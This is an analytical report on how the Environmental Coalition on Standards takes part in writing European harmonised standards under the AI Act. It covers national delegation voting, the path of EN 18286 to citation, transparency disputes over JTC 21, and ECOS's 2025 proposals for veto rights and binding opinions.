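# ECOS on votes, vetoes and environmental interests in European AI standards

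## What ECOS is and how a European AI standard is made

ECOS, the Environmental Coalition on Standards, is a Brussels-based non-governmental organisation that represents environmental interests in the writing of technical standards. A technical standard is an agreed document on how to make, test or manage something, and most standards matter only to the industry that uses them. Some European standards, called harmonised standards, also have legal weight. The European Commission orders them to supply the technical detail of an EU law, and a company that follows one counts as complying with the parts of the law it covers. The EU's AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, relies on harmonised standards for the systems it classes as high-risk.

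Household appliances show why an environmental group would work on standards. *The Use of Standards in Legislation and Policies*, a paper Degallaix wrote for ECOS, describes European test methods that tested fridge-freezers with the doors shut and the fresh-food compartment empty, and dishwashers on an efficient programme that few households use. Standards committees had chosen these test conditions, and the energy class on the label depended on them.

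### History, mandate and money

Six environmental organisations, including the European Environmental Bureau, WWF Europe and Friends of the Earth Europe, founded ECOS in 2001. According to its *25 years on the green line to standards*, ECOS became an associate member of CEN in 2003, had 16 member organisations by 2006 and now has more than 60, from 30 countries. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, are the two European standardisation organisations whose members are national standards bodies and national electrotechnical committees.

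The mandate comes from Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, which governs how the EU uses standards. Article 5 requires the European standardisation organisations to enable small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups to take part. Article 6 deals with small firms' access to standards, and Article 16 allows the EU to fund the European bodies that represent these interests. Annex III sets the conditions for recognising these bodies, which are therefore called "Annex III organisations". ECOS gained that status for the environment in 2014, which gave it the right to take part in all European technical committees. It is also a member of ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, and an observer on the Committee on Standards, the member-state committee that assists the Commission, as ECOS's *Standards & standardisation policy* sets out.

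ECOS spent €2,125,536 on standardisation in 2024, according to its *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision*, a response to a Commission consultation on reforming the Regulation. An EU operating grant covered €1,519,473 of this, about 71%. The work took the equivalent of 16 full-time staff, and ECOS hired outside specialists for particular committees.

Without the grant, ECOS would have to find €1.5 million a year elsewhere or give up much of its committee work. The Commission, which co-funds ECOS, also orders harmonised standards and decides whether to accept them. ECOS also has a financial interest in its argument, made in the same response, that civil society, the member states and the Commission invest too little in standardisation. None of this shows that the Commission dictates ECOS's positions. The grant rests on a legal provision for under-represented interests, and ECOS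 openly criticises the system that the Commission oversees. The 71% is a share of spending on standardisation, so it is little guide to how far ECOS as a whole depends on EU money.

### Who holds the votes

CEN and CENELEC follow the national delegation principle, under which national members, each representing one country, hold the votes on a draft standard. Each country settles its position in a mirror committee, a national committee that follows the work of the European one. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists a national committee on "foundational standards and conformity" as responsible for the first AI Act standard. A German company, university or charity that wants to influence the German vote does so in that committee.

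The national bodies that vote on a European standard must also implement it in their own countries. Once CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard, these bodies have to withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. An Annex III organisation works directly at European level, belongs to no national delegation and has no vote.

### One standard from request to citation

EN 18286 is the first standard to complete the route under the AI Act. It covers quality management, which means the procedures a provider of AI systems uses to govern, document and check its own work. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system.

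The Commission started the process in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, by issuing a standardisation request (a formal order for standards) numbered M/593. In June 2025, with the final law in force, it replaced this request with a revised one, M/613. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, links EN 18286 to both numbers. At this stage the Commission decides the subject and the deadline, and CEN and CENELEC decide whether to accept the job. The AI Act obliges the Commission to consult relevant stakeholders while it prepares a request, and ECOS can follow the process from its seat on the Committee on Standards. The request matters to environmental groups because it determines which subjects the standards must address. The Act requires the Commission to ask for documents on AI's use of energy and other resources.

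JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, was responsible for the drafting. According to CEN-CENELEC, its five working groups include more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, and found it unsuitable because it is based on a different understanding of "risk" from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore needed its own European text.

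The experts in the working groups settle a draft's wording by consensus. Annex III organisations can attend the meetings, comment and propose text. The consumer organisation ANEC did this for EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Commission officials attend on similar terms. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without voting rights and take no part in the drafting. They have more influence than this role suggests, because everyone at the meetings knows that the Commission will later accept or refuse the finished standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act and criticised, among other things, the level of technical detail and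 how the standards fitted together.

A finished draft goes to enquiry, where anyone may comment and the national members vote based on the positions of their mirror committees. An Annex III organisation may submit a formal opinion, but this does not count in the result. CEN and CENELEC then normally revise the text in light of the comments and put it to a formal vote, which the national members again decide.

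CEN and CENELEC shortened this route for the AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and that a standard with a positive enquiry could be published without a formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. This hurts ECOS and anyone else who relies on comments, because even a persuasive objection cannot change the first edition on the short route if the national members have approved the draft. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. The announcement listed the quality-management draft as next in line for enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reported that standard's publication but not whether a formal vote took place. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker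 of technology regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July 2026.

Publication by CEN and CENELEC gives a standard no special legal effect. The Commission must first assess it. In many fields it uses outside contractors, called harmonised standards (HAS) consultants, but for the AI Act it chose to use its own staff. The AI Office, which supervises the Act, assesses standards against the consultants' checklist, with support from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. A standard should agree with EU legislation without reinterpreting it, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce. Its requirements should also concern the product and not the competence or resources of the company behind it, a criterion that fits poorly with a quality-management standard, which is about the company. The Commission's description of the assessment includes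 no role for Annex III organisations, though they can still write to the officials who carry it out.

On 14 October 2026 the Commission cited EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard took legal effect under the Act. The European Parliament or a member state can still lodge a formal objection under Article 11 of the Regulation, after which the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. ECOS cannot lodge an objection itself and can only try to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

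### What citation changes in law

Citing a standard creates a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a high-risk system that meets a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, but no others. A company may prove compliance another way, but Degallaix notes that most choose the standard because it is the cheapest and safest option.

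Article 40 does not quite fit EN 18286. It attaches the presumption of conformity to the technical requirements for high-risk systems, which are in one section of the Act, but the quality-management duty in Article 17 is in the next section. The Commission has nonetheless treated Article 17 as a duty for which a standard can give the presumption.

The Court of Justice of the EU held in October 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The case, *James Elliott Construction*, arose from an Irish builder's dispute over defective stone. Private bodies write the standards, but the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, and the requirements of the underlying legislation govern the content. The Court added that a standard has legal effects even though companies may prove compliance by other means.

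For ECOS, this makes committee decisions more important. Degallaix argues from the ruling that legislators should leave only technical detail to standards bodies, not political choices about health, safety or the environment. She also points to a case against Greece in which the Court found that public hospitals could not reject medical devices carrying the CE mark of conformity, even on public-health grounds, without first using the official safeguard procedure. On her reading, a weak harmonised standard permits weak products and also makes it harder for public buyers to insist on better ones. That is a fair inference from the hospital case, but a case about medical devices cannot settle how the same principle would apply to AI systems.

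The ruling has also contributed to a dispute about secrecy. In 2024 the Court held, in *Public.Resource.Org*, that an overriding public interest justifies access to harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, then complained to the Ombudsman that the public could see neither the minutes of JTC 21's meetings nor the affiliations of its experts. The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the Court's reasoning does not extend to drafts and minutes. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman countered that the Court had taken no position on those documents. Her inquiry led to a request on 27 November, which she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency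 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Dates and the state of the standards

The standards are late, and the lateness has moved the law. M/593 set a deadline of April 2025 and its successor one of August 2025; CEN and CENELEC missed both. In June 2026 the EU's legislators approved an amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, lists the dates that now apply:

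| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the AI Act's own Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate | 2 August 2028 |

Annex III in this table is an annex to the AI Act and is unrelated to the annex to Regulation 1025/2012 under which ECOS has its status.

On 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only AI Act standard in the Official Journal. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and had another 35 in development. The 18 include technical reports and other texts that give no presumption of conformity. Those in development included a draft on evaluating the environmental impact of AI and the standards on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and the quality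 of datasets, which cover most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

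## What ECOS says is wrong with national delegation, and how far it fits the AI committee

ECOS objects that, under national delegation, a European vote can be no more balanced than the national committees behind it. Aissani and Ruiz (2025) made this argument for ECOS in *European standards*, a July 2025 submission on the revision of Regulation 1025/2012. They wrote about European standards in general and did not discuss JTC 21.

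### How the imbalance reaches a European vote

ECOS's first objection is the cost of taking part. A company that sends an engineer to a standards committee can treat the cost as an investment, because the standard will affect what it can sell. An environmental group sells nothing, so it never earns the money back. This comparison comes from *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a report that ECOS led for the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, a Commission expert group. Some national bodies also charge a fee for each committee. Aissani and Ruiz identify two other barriers, a lack of technical expertise and access conditions that differ from country to country.

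Few environmental groups therefore attend the mirror committees. According to Aissani and Ruiz, the national standards bodies consist mainly of experts from private companies, who do most to shape the national position. The national body then takes that position to CEN or CENELEC and votes accordingly. By the ballot, each country has already settled the position that ECOS would need to change.

Aissani and Ruiz object to industry majorities only in standards that support public policy, where they want member states to correct the under-representation of other interests. They call organised industry representation "necessary and valid" for voluntary specifications that matter only to the market.

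The weak point in ECOS's argument is its claim about who sits in the mirror committees. ECOS and its partners in the High-Level Forum could not compile data on each interest's share of national technical committees. They did have figures from a parallel peer review of national standards bodies, in which 57% of the bodies gave small firms and societal groups permanent places in their governing or advisory structures and 27% had no such measures. But a place in those structures is not the same as a seat on the committee that decides how a country votes. ISO, the global standards body, counted consumer interests as less than 1% of the stakeholders recorded in its technical bodies, but that figure does not cover environmental groups. ECOS's picture of the mirror committees is plausible and agrees with its members' experience, but nobody has measured it across Europe.

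### What happens in national committees

Rolland, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected that experience in *Access granted?*, a toolkit for national bodies, governments and environmental groups. Germany has the most developed arrangements of the four countries they describe. DIN charges environmental organisations the same committee fees as corporations. A coordination office called KNU uses money from the federal environment ministry to pay for these fees, travel and experts' time. It supports 21 experts from ten organisations in about 50 committees and working groups.

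Even with this support, the German groups lost an argument that mattered to them over ISO 14068, an international standard on climate neutrality. Two of them joined the mirror committees for the standard, wanting it to require a binding path for cutting emissions and to exclude carbon offsetting, the practice of paying for reductions elsewhere. DIN adopted many of their points, but its final position did not call for excluding offsetting, and it voted for the standard.

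Greece charges no fee and holds most meetings online. Ecocity, a volunteer-based group, prepared comments on ISO 59004, a standard on the circular economy, with technical help from ECOS. The Greek standards body put most of them into its national position. But Greece has no public funding for the staff time this takes, and few Greek environmental groups know that standards matter to them.

In Sweden, the standards body charges a fee for each committee. A government grant can cover the fee, travel and a daily allowance, but not the expert's working time. Participation is mostly free in Portugal, but the Portuguese environmental group ZERO could not stay as involved in standards for low-carbon cement after its project funding ran out.

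Fees are therefore only part of the explanation, and probably the easier part to fix. The harder problem in Greece and Portugal is paying someone to follow a standard for the years it takes to write. ISO 14068 also complicates ECOS's causal argument, because the German groups had money, expertise and seats and still did not get the national position they wanted. Better attendance can change a country's position without giving environmental groups control of it, which is how a consensus committee is supposed to work. The toolkit collects good practice from ECOS's own members, so it does not show how often participation succeeds.

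Access has since improved in Belgium and France. According to ECOS's *Access granted?*, a review of its work in 2025 that shares the toolkit's title, the Belgian standards body agreed to let environmental groups, consumer organisations and trade unions take part free of charge from January 2026. In France, the director of an ECOS member joined the board of the national standards body, with funding from the ecology ministry.

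### Standards that begin at ISO and IEC

Many European standards start as international ones. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, for adopting international texts in Europe. As of June 2023, 34.4% of CEN's standards originated in ISO and 74.4% of CENELEC's in IEC. Aissani and Ruiz use these figures to argue that Europe is outsourcing its standard-setting, but the figures include many standards with no legal role. A more useful figure, from the ECOS workstream report, is that about 40% of the European standards that support EU legislation are identical or nearly identical to an ISO or IEC publication.

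ECOS has weaker rights on this route than in Europe. At ISO and IEC it must apply to each committee for "liaison" status, and the committee's national members vote on the request. The rules set no deadline for handling applications, so ECOS can miss a commenting round while it waits. Some committees have refused ECOS and the organisations that represent trade unions and small firms. A liaison organisation can comment on drafts but has no vote, and ISO and IEC have no equivalent of the formal opinion.

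ECOS can instead wait and comment on the text during the European enquiry. By then the experts at ISO or IEC have already reached a consensus, and ECOS cannot defend its comments at the international meeting that deals with them. ECOS had 38 liaisons with ISO and 13 with IEC in January 2025, so it is not generally excluded, but these obstacles make its access depend on the goodwill of the same national bodies whose balance it criticises.

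### Repairing national delegation

ECOS wants to keep national delegation. The High-Level Forum report, which CEN and CENELEC supported, counts reliance on it among Europe's strengths in international work, because an improvement in a national committee benefits both the European and the international vote. ECOS's *National standardisation* calls this a "knock-on effect" and describes national committees as the entry point to the levels above them.

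Aissani and Ruiz want the access measures that Article 6 of the Regulation provides for small firms to cover societal groups too. They want the law, which now calls only for efforts to include people, to aim for actual results. They also want committees to publish online which interests their members represent. The High-Level Forum report recommends national funding and calls on European national bodies to vote for ECOS's liaison requests at ISO and IEC instead of abstaining.

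ECOS took the same position when the EU amended the Regulation in 2022. For standards requested by the Commission, the amendment lets only representatives of the national standards bodies decide whether to accept a request, take on new work, or adopt, revise or withdraw a standard. The Commission had worried in its proposal that some European standards organisations consisted mainly of economic operators with voting rights, while civil society and public authorities had a limited role. That description fits ETSI, where companies are members and vote directly. CEN and CENELEC already left these decisions to national members, so the amendment changed much less for them.

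In its input on the proposal, ECOS accepted the central role of national bodies but asked that they facilitate participation and consensus among all interested parties at home before their representatives took a decision. This would have made inclusion a condition of the national bodies' exclusive power, but a fairly weak one, because a national body could claim to have "facilitated" participation by allowing groups to attend even if they could not afford to. The legislators adopted the amendment without this wording, so it moved power from companies in ETSI to national bodies whose own balance ECOS doubts.

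### Who takes part in JTC 21

None of these ECOS papers contains a statement on JTC 21, so applying their argument to the AI committee is an inference. The point about national voting clearly applies, because JTC 21 works under CEN and CENELEC rules and national members hold the votes. It is much harder to establish whether industry dominates the positions behind those votes.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no official statistics on the affiliations of the committee's experts. The online platform JTC 21 uses shows only which national body appointed each expert. A code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about each other's identities and employers.

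The best available evidence is a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This counts against the claim in Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint that a few large companies dominate the work. But the survey results are on a closed platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts replied. "Independents" could also include consultants with industry clients, and the complaint asked for those clients to be disclosed. The survey concerns the experts who draft European texts, while ECOS's argument is about the national mirror committees. A balanced drafting group could still send its text to unbalanced national voters.

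The Commission also defended a strong industry presence, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies will be the main users of the standards. ECOS would accept the need for industry experts, but it generally holds that other interests must also be represented when a standard has legal weight.

Several of those other interests are well represented in JTC 21. Small Business Standards (SBS), the Annex III organisation for small firms, leads the working group on quality management and risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The Commission described ECOS as "less active", seemingly monitoring the work without actively joining technical discussions.

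Reported attendance at the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 is consistent with this. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) names ANEC, ETUC, SBS, Equinet (a network of equality bodies), 5Rights Foundation (a children's rights group) and ForHumanity (a non-profit that works on auditing AI) among the civil society participants. It does not name ECOS, though the list may be incomplete. Representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, came as members of their national delegations, so the national route is open to at least some non-commercial groups.

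Limited capacity is a more likely reason for ECOS's low activity in JTC 21 than barriers at national level, because ECOS has an automatic right to join the committee. It has a small staff for all its standardisation work, and most of the AI Act standards cover subjects far from its mandate, such as bias, oversight and cybersecurity. The exception is a draft on measuring the environmental impact of AI, which JTC 21 approved as a new project in autumn 2025. If ECOS and its national members stay out of that work too, the committee will have few people whose job is to speak for the environment.

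The argument about international standards fits JTC 21 only in part. The committee wrote the quality-management standard in Europe, so the Annex III organisations had their full European rights from the start. ISO and IEC lead the drafting of the standard on logging, the automatic recording of events in an AI system. ETUC's newsletter for November 2025 reported that the committee's experts had been invited to work on the ballot through their national bodies, the route ECOS considers the most unequal.

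### The shortcuts of October 2025

The decision to speed up the AI standards is the clearest test of ECOS's general demands. Three months before the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted the shorter route, Aissani and Ruiz listed the stages any fast track should keep.

| Stage | What ECOS asked for in general | What CEN and CENELEC decided for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | All relevant stakeholders take part and build consensus | A small group of already active experts completes six drafts, then working groups receive them for information and final comments |
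| Enquiry | Keep it, preserve the handling of comments and allow enough time for national consultation | Enquiry stays open to everyone, but comments wait for the next version if there is no formal vote |
| Formal vote | Keep it | Skip it if the enquiry result is positive |

The conflict over the formal vote is clear, but the effect on drafting depends on how the small group behaves. A working group that receives a nearly finished text can still object, but reopening a settled draft is harder than shaping an early one, especially for an organisation that was not among the "already active" experts.

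CEN-CENELEC defended the package as a balance between speed and inclusiveness. They argued that the AI work had attracted the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation and that working groups would see every draft before the enquiry. They also said they had consulted the Annex III organisations, but did not report what any of them had advised, so this does not establish whether ECOS consented or objected.

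ECOS is open to faster standard-setting. Aissani and Ruiz want standards bodies to shorten or cancel administrative stages where possible, and reject negotiations over longer deadlines. If standards still come late, they accept that the Commission may, with proper consultation, fall back on "common specifications", which are technical rules it adopts itself. On that view, the late AI standards could justify a different route, as long as affected groups could still influence the text.

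ETUC reported in the November 2025 newsletter that experts in JTC 21's working groups had raised concerns, and that the committee's chair had prepared an implementation plan to take them into account. The newsletter does not identify the experts, describe their concerns or attribute those concerns to ECOS.

The Commission supported the measures and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. According to ETUC, it also said at the Copenhagen plenary that it would assess every standard it had requested before the standard went to enquiry. That should prevent a late rejection. It also means that drafters receive the Commission's objections while they can still change the first edition, whereas an environmental group's enquiry comments may have to wait for a revision.

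It is hard to judge the small drafting group from the results so far. The quality-management standard moved fastest, but the ordinary working group had agreed its text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. The enquiry on that standard ran until 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but in late October that year the quality-management standard was still the only one the Commission had cited.

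### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, and she opened her inquiry on 26 September. The organisation wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups to JTC 21. These would require disclosure of the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes, as well as a more balanced membership.

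The European Commission replied that its rules on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. That is a reasonable objection to copying the rules in full, but not to publishing committee members' employers, because that would exclude nobody. On publishing employers, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

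The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the record published with the European Commission (2026) reply. She concluded in her summary that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that transparency is important when preparing measures that play a key role in EU law, and two days later she publicly asked the Commission to be more transparent.

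Her decision concerns the Commission's supervision. It does not establish that JTC 21 or the mirror committees behind it are balanced, and the affiliations that could show whether they are remain private. ECOS was not the complainant, but it demands that standards committees in general publish their members' interests. If JTC 21 and its mirror committees did so, they would provide the missing evidence.

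## Votes, vetoes and binding opinions

Publishing committee members' interests would show who is behind each national vote but would give ECOS no power over the result. In 2025 ECOS proposed measures that would give it that power and would go further than a vote.

### What ECOS asked for in 2025

On 14 October 2025, Aissani and Evans (2025) complained on ECOS's behalf in *Standards need to work for everyone* that civil society groups can often take part only as "an observer without voting rights". The article demands compulsory involvement of under-represented groups at every level, better access conditions, and support for their experts, but none of these three demands mentions voting rights. It also calls for "mechanisms to redress civil society's unequal representation", though this wording is vague.

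ECOS was more specific in December 2025, when it answered the Commission's consultation on revising Regulation 1025/2012. In *Complementary responses to the Public Consultation on the Revision of the regulation*, Aissani and Ruiz wrote that even if the under-represented groups had votes, a majority of other interests would probably still outnumber them. They recommended considering veto rights or binding formal opinions instead, and suggested giving Annex III organisations a say when standards are cited. In its main response to the questionnaire, ECOS also called for "alternative mechanisms to traditional voting rights" and named vetoes and binding opinions.

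ECOS worded its proposals cautiously, writing that vetoes and binding opinions "should be considered" and that a say when standards are cited "could be explored". It argued that votes would achieve little while representation is so unbalanced, but did not reject them in principle.

Its stated aim is to make industry experts engage more constructively with civil society while still negotiating a text. A power to block would serve that aim even if ECOS never used it, because companies that need a standard would have a reason to settle ECOS's concerns early. A vote that is unlikely to change the result gives them much less reason to do so. As with ECOS's earlier papers, applying these proposals to AI standards is an inference.

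### From an opinion to a veto

ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have had the right to submit formal opinions since January 2017, and SBS gained it in September 2024. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization*, an organisation uploads its opinion to the balloting platform during the enquiry or the formal vote and describes how it has taken part in the work. National members can see the opinion while the ballot is open, so it may influence them.

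When the ballot closes, the technical committee decides how to follow up. After a formal vote, it must consider an unfavourable opinion at the first opportunity, usually its next meeting, but it does not have to change the text. An organisation that wants different wording has to submit separate comments. If an AI standard skips the formal vote, the organisations lose their second chance to give an opinion.

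The table compares this right with the alternatives. ECOS has not explained how a veto or a binding opinion would work, so those entries follow the ordinary meaning of the terms.

| Power | Who holds it | When it acts | What it can stop | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal opinion | The four Annex III organisations, today | Enquiry and formal vote | Nothing by itself | A committee can note the opinion and carry on |
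| Vote | National members today; Annex III organisations would join them | The same ballots | A draft with only just enough national support | An organisation could trade its vote on a subject outside its field |
| Binding opinion | Annex III organisations, if the EU adopted the idea | Probably the same stages as today's opinion | A draft that does not follow the opinion | An organisation could impose wording that everyone else rejects |
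| Veto | Annex III organisations, if the EU adopted the idea | Before adoption | Any draft, whatever its national support | An organisation could hold up a standard to win an unrelated concession |

The binding opinion is the vaguest of these ideas and could be the most powerful. If it only required a committee to resolve a complaint before going further, it would work much like a temporary veto. If it required the committee to accept ECOS's position, ECOS could put a requirement into a standard even if no national member supported it, whereas a veto can only stop a text.

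A veto would not help ECOS with one of its own examples. Aissani and Evans complain that out-of-date standards keep low-carbon cement off the EU market and that established companies defend those standards to protect their position. Blocking a new cement standard would leave the old one in force. Vetoes might even hurt ECOS, because if all four Annex III organisations had them, SBS could stop a stricter environmental requirement that it considered too expensive for small firms.

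ECOS already has some influence, even though it has no power to block standards. Aissani and Evans report that it has brought environmental interests into more than 200 standards and makes over 100 technical contributions a year. They also say it greatly changed the outcome of a European standard on the circular design of fishing gear. These are ECOS's own claims, and Aissani and Evans don't report how many arguments it lost. Still, the claims suggest that expertise can win concessions under the present rules, at least where a committee is willing to listen.

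### When four votes would change a result

If the four Annex III organisations had one vote each alongside CEN's 34 national members, they would together have 4 of 38 votes, or 10.5%. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone votes, all votes count equally and a draft needs 55% in favour. In practice, CEN and CENELEC give large countries more weight.

If only the 34 national members voted, a draft would need 19 votes in favour (55% of 34 is 18.7). If the four organisations also voted, it would need 21 (55% of 38 is 20.9). If all four opposed the draft, those 21 votes would have to come from national members.

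| National votes | Share in favour, national members only | How the four organisations vote | Share in favour, all 38 votes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 for, 4 against | 88.2% | Against | 78.9% | Still passes |
| 21 for, 13 against | 61.8% | Against | 55.3% | Still passes |
| 20 for, 14 against | 58.8% | Against | 52.6% | Now fails |
| 18 for, 16 against | 52.9% | For | 57.9% | Now passes |

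Under these rules, the four organisations could defeat a draft only if it had 19 or 20 national votes, and could rescue one only if it had 17 or 18. Voting alone, ECOS would have 1 of 35 votes, or 2.9%. It could defeat a draft with exactly 19 national votes but could not rescue any draft.

Weighting votes by population would make it harder to give these organisations a vote. An environmental coalition has no population, so someone would have to invent a weight for it. The choice of weight could matter more than the decision to let the coalition vote.

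ECOS is mostly right about the arithmetic. Committees draft by consensus, so a text should normally reach the ballot with broad support, and four votes would then make no difference. The example also overstates the four organisations' influence by treating them as a bloc, because small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups will not always want the same thing.

But being outnumbered does not alone make a vote worthless. In this example, Malta's standards body would also have a single vote and be just as heavily outnumbered. ECOS's argument also depends on the claim that most national votes reflect industry's interests and would therefore go against ECOS. That is plausible, but the evidence on mirror committees is too limited to establish it. Votes could also matter on the contested drafts that ECOS cares about most, where national members are divided.

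### Who would answer for a veto

National members must implement the standards they adopt, but ECOS would have no such duty. CEN and CENELEC stress that the current formal opinion leaves the national delegation principle intact. A veto would breach that principle by letting one organisation override every country, which is hard to reconcile with ECOS's support for it.

ECOS answers that standards with legal weight have to balance private and public interests, and that national bodies cannot provide this balance alone. This is a good argument for some public check on the standards, but it does not follow that ECOS should exercise it.

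ECOS wants the revised Regulation to state that Annex III organisations represent public policy interests in the search for consensus. This is a large claim, because Parliament and the member states decide what the law should achieve, the Commission checks whether a standard achieves it, and one of the Annex III organisations, SBS, speaks for businesses. ECOS's legal recognition and broad membership are a sound basis for giving advice, but a weaker one for blocking a text that elected governments and the Commission might accept. The Commission's grant to ECOS is a further complication, because the EU would be funding an organisation that could stop standards the Commission had ordered.

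Unless each organisation's veto were limited to its own field, ECOS could block an AI standard on bias or human oversight. Such a limit would remove some of the difficulty, but somebody would have to decide which parts of a standard count as environmental. ECOS has not said whether it wants a limit or who would settle disputes about it.

The proposals also leave a gap on double representation, which ECOS's written comments on them do not address. ECOS encourages its member groups to join mirror committees, as German groups did for the standard on climate neutrality. With a European vote, the same network could help decide Germany's position and then vote again. A veto would let it stop a standard even after losing the argument in every country. Access to the national votes is already unequal, because a multinational company can seek influence in several mirror committees through its subsidiaries,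 but the company has no separate vote at CEN.

### Deadlock and delay

Aissani and Ruiz want strict deadlines for harmonised standards, which are hard to reconcile with a veto. For example, if civil society had no meaningful say in a standard from outside the European system, they want an opportunity to revise it "until all concerns are adequately considered". They do not say who would decide when that has happened.

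ECOS has not directly answered the objection that vetoes would cause deadlock, but its papers contain parts of an answer. It blames existing delays on unclear standardisation requests, slow administrative procedures and experts who do not know the rules, not on disagreements with civil society. ECOS also has reason to want work finished on time, because it must apply for funding in advance and may have no money left to attend if a committee overruns. Other participants could then use its absence to undo earlier agreements.

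This should make ECOS reluctant to prolong a negotiation. It could also have the opposite effect, because if ECOS can no longer afford to attend meetings, a veto would be the cheapest way to keep its influence.

A veto could send a dispute to the Commission instead of ending the matter. The Commission could then settle it through common specifications, its own technical rules, which ECOS already accepts as a fallback. This would leave the final decision with a public authority. ECOS has not linked vetoes to common specifications, and companies would probably object that any Annex III organisation could then take a standard away from the committee.

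The AI Act's high-risk rules have already been postponed. Vetoing a weak standard might lead to a better one, but the delay might also add to the pressure to postpone the rules again, which would leave people without the Act's protection for longer.

### A say at citation

ECOS's suggestion about citation has received less attention than the veto, but it is easier to defend. National members would still decide whether to adopt a standard, and the Commission would still decide whether to give it legal effect. An Annex III organisation could try to block the presumption of conformity without blocking the standard, which companies could still use voluntarily.

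Aissani and Ruiz want the Commission to take these organisations' opinions into account at this stage, especially unfavourable ones. ECOS also recommends asking the organisations whether the committee properly considered their views. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its standardisation request for AI already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have enabled small firms and societal groups to participate. An Annex III organisation's own account would be a useful check on those reports.

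The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the text meets the legal requirements and the drafters followed the proper procedure. An objection could therefore succeed if a standard falls short of the law, but probably not if the standard is lawful but unambitious. A refusal at this stage would come after years of drafting. To make refusals less likely, Aissani and Ruiz want the Commission to follow the work closely from the start. They also want it to decide on citation within a fixed time.

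### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

The Commission planned to present the revision at the end of the third quarter of 2026 as part of a package called the European Product Act, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*. The package also covers the EU's general framework for product laws and its rules on market surveillance, the official checks on products already on sale. CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* supports revising the three together, as does Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries.

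The standardisation proposal arrived slightly late. The Commission announced it on 6 October 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The new law would repeal Regulation 1025/2012, according to Adach's analysis for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open-source technology (*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

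Speed and competitiveness are central to the plan. EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) records that Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, described the revision at a hearing in March as a core part of the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic programme. The Commission now expects its measures to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four.

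EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the proposal. European and national standards organisations would have stronger obligations to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities participate effectively, and would face new transparency and accountability requirements. The summary mentions no votes, vetoes or binding opinions for Annex III organisations.

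Stronger obligations would address ECOS's complaint that access does not guarantee effective participation, but how much they would help depends on enforcement. A standards body would have a strong reason to change if it could lose money or recognition for excluding civil society, but not if it only had to write another report. Even a well-enforced duty to include ECOS would not give it the power to stop a draft.

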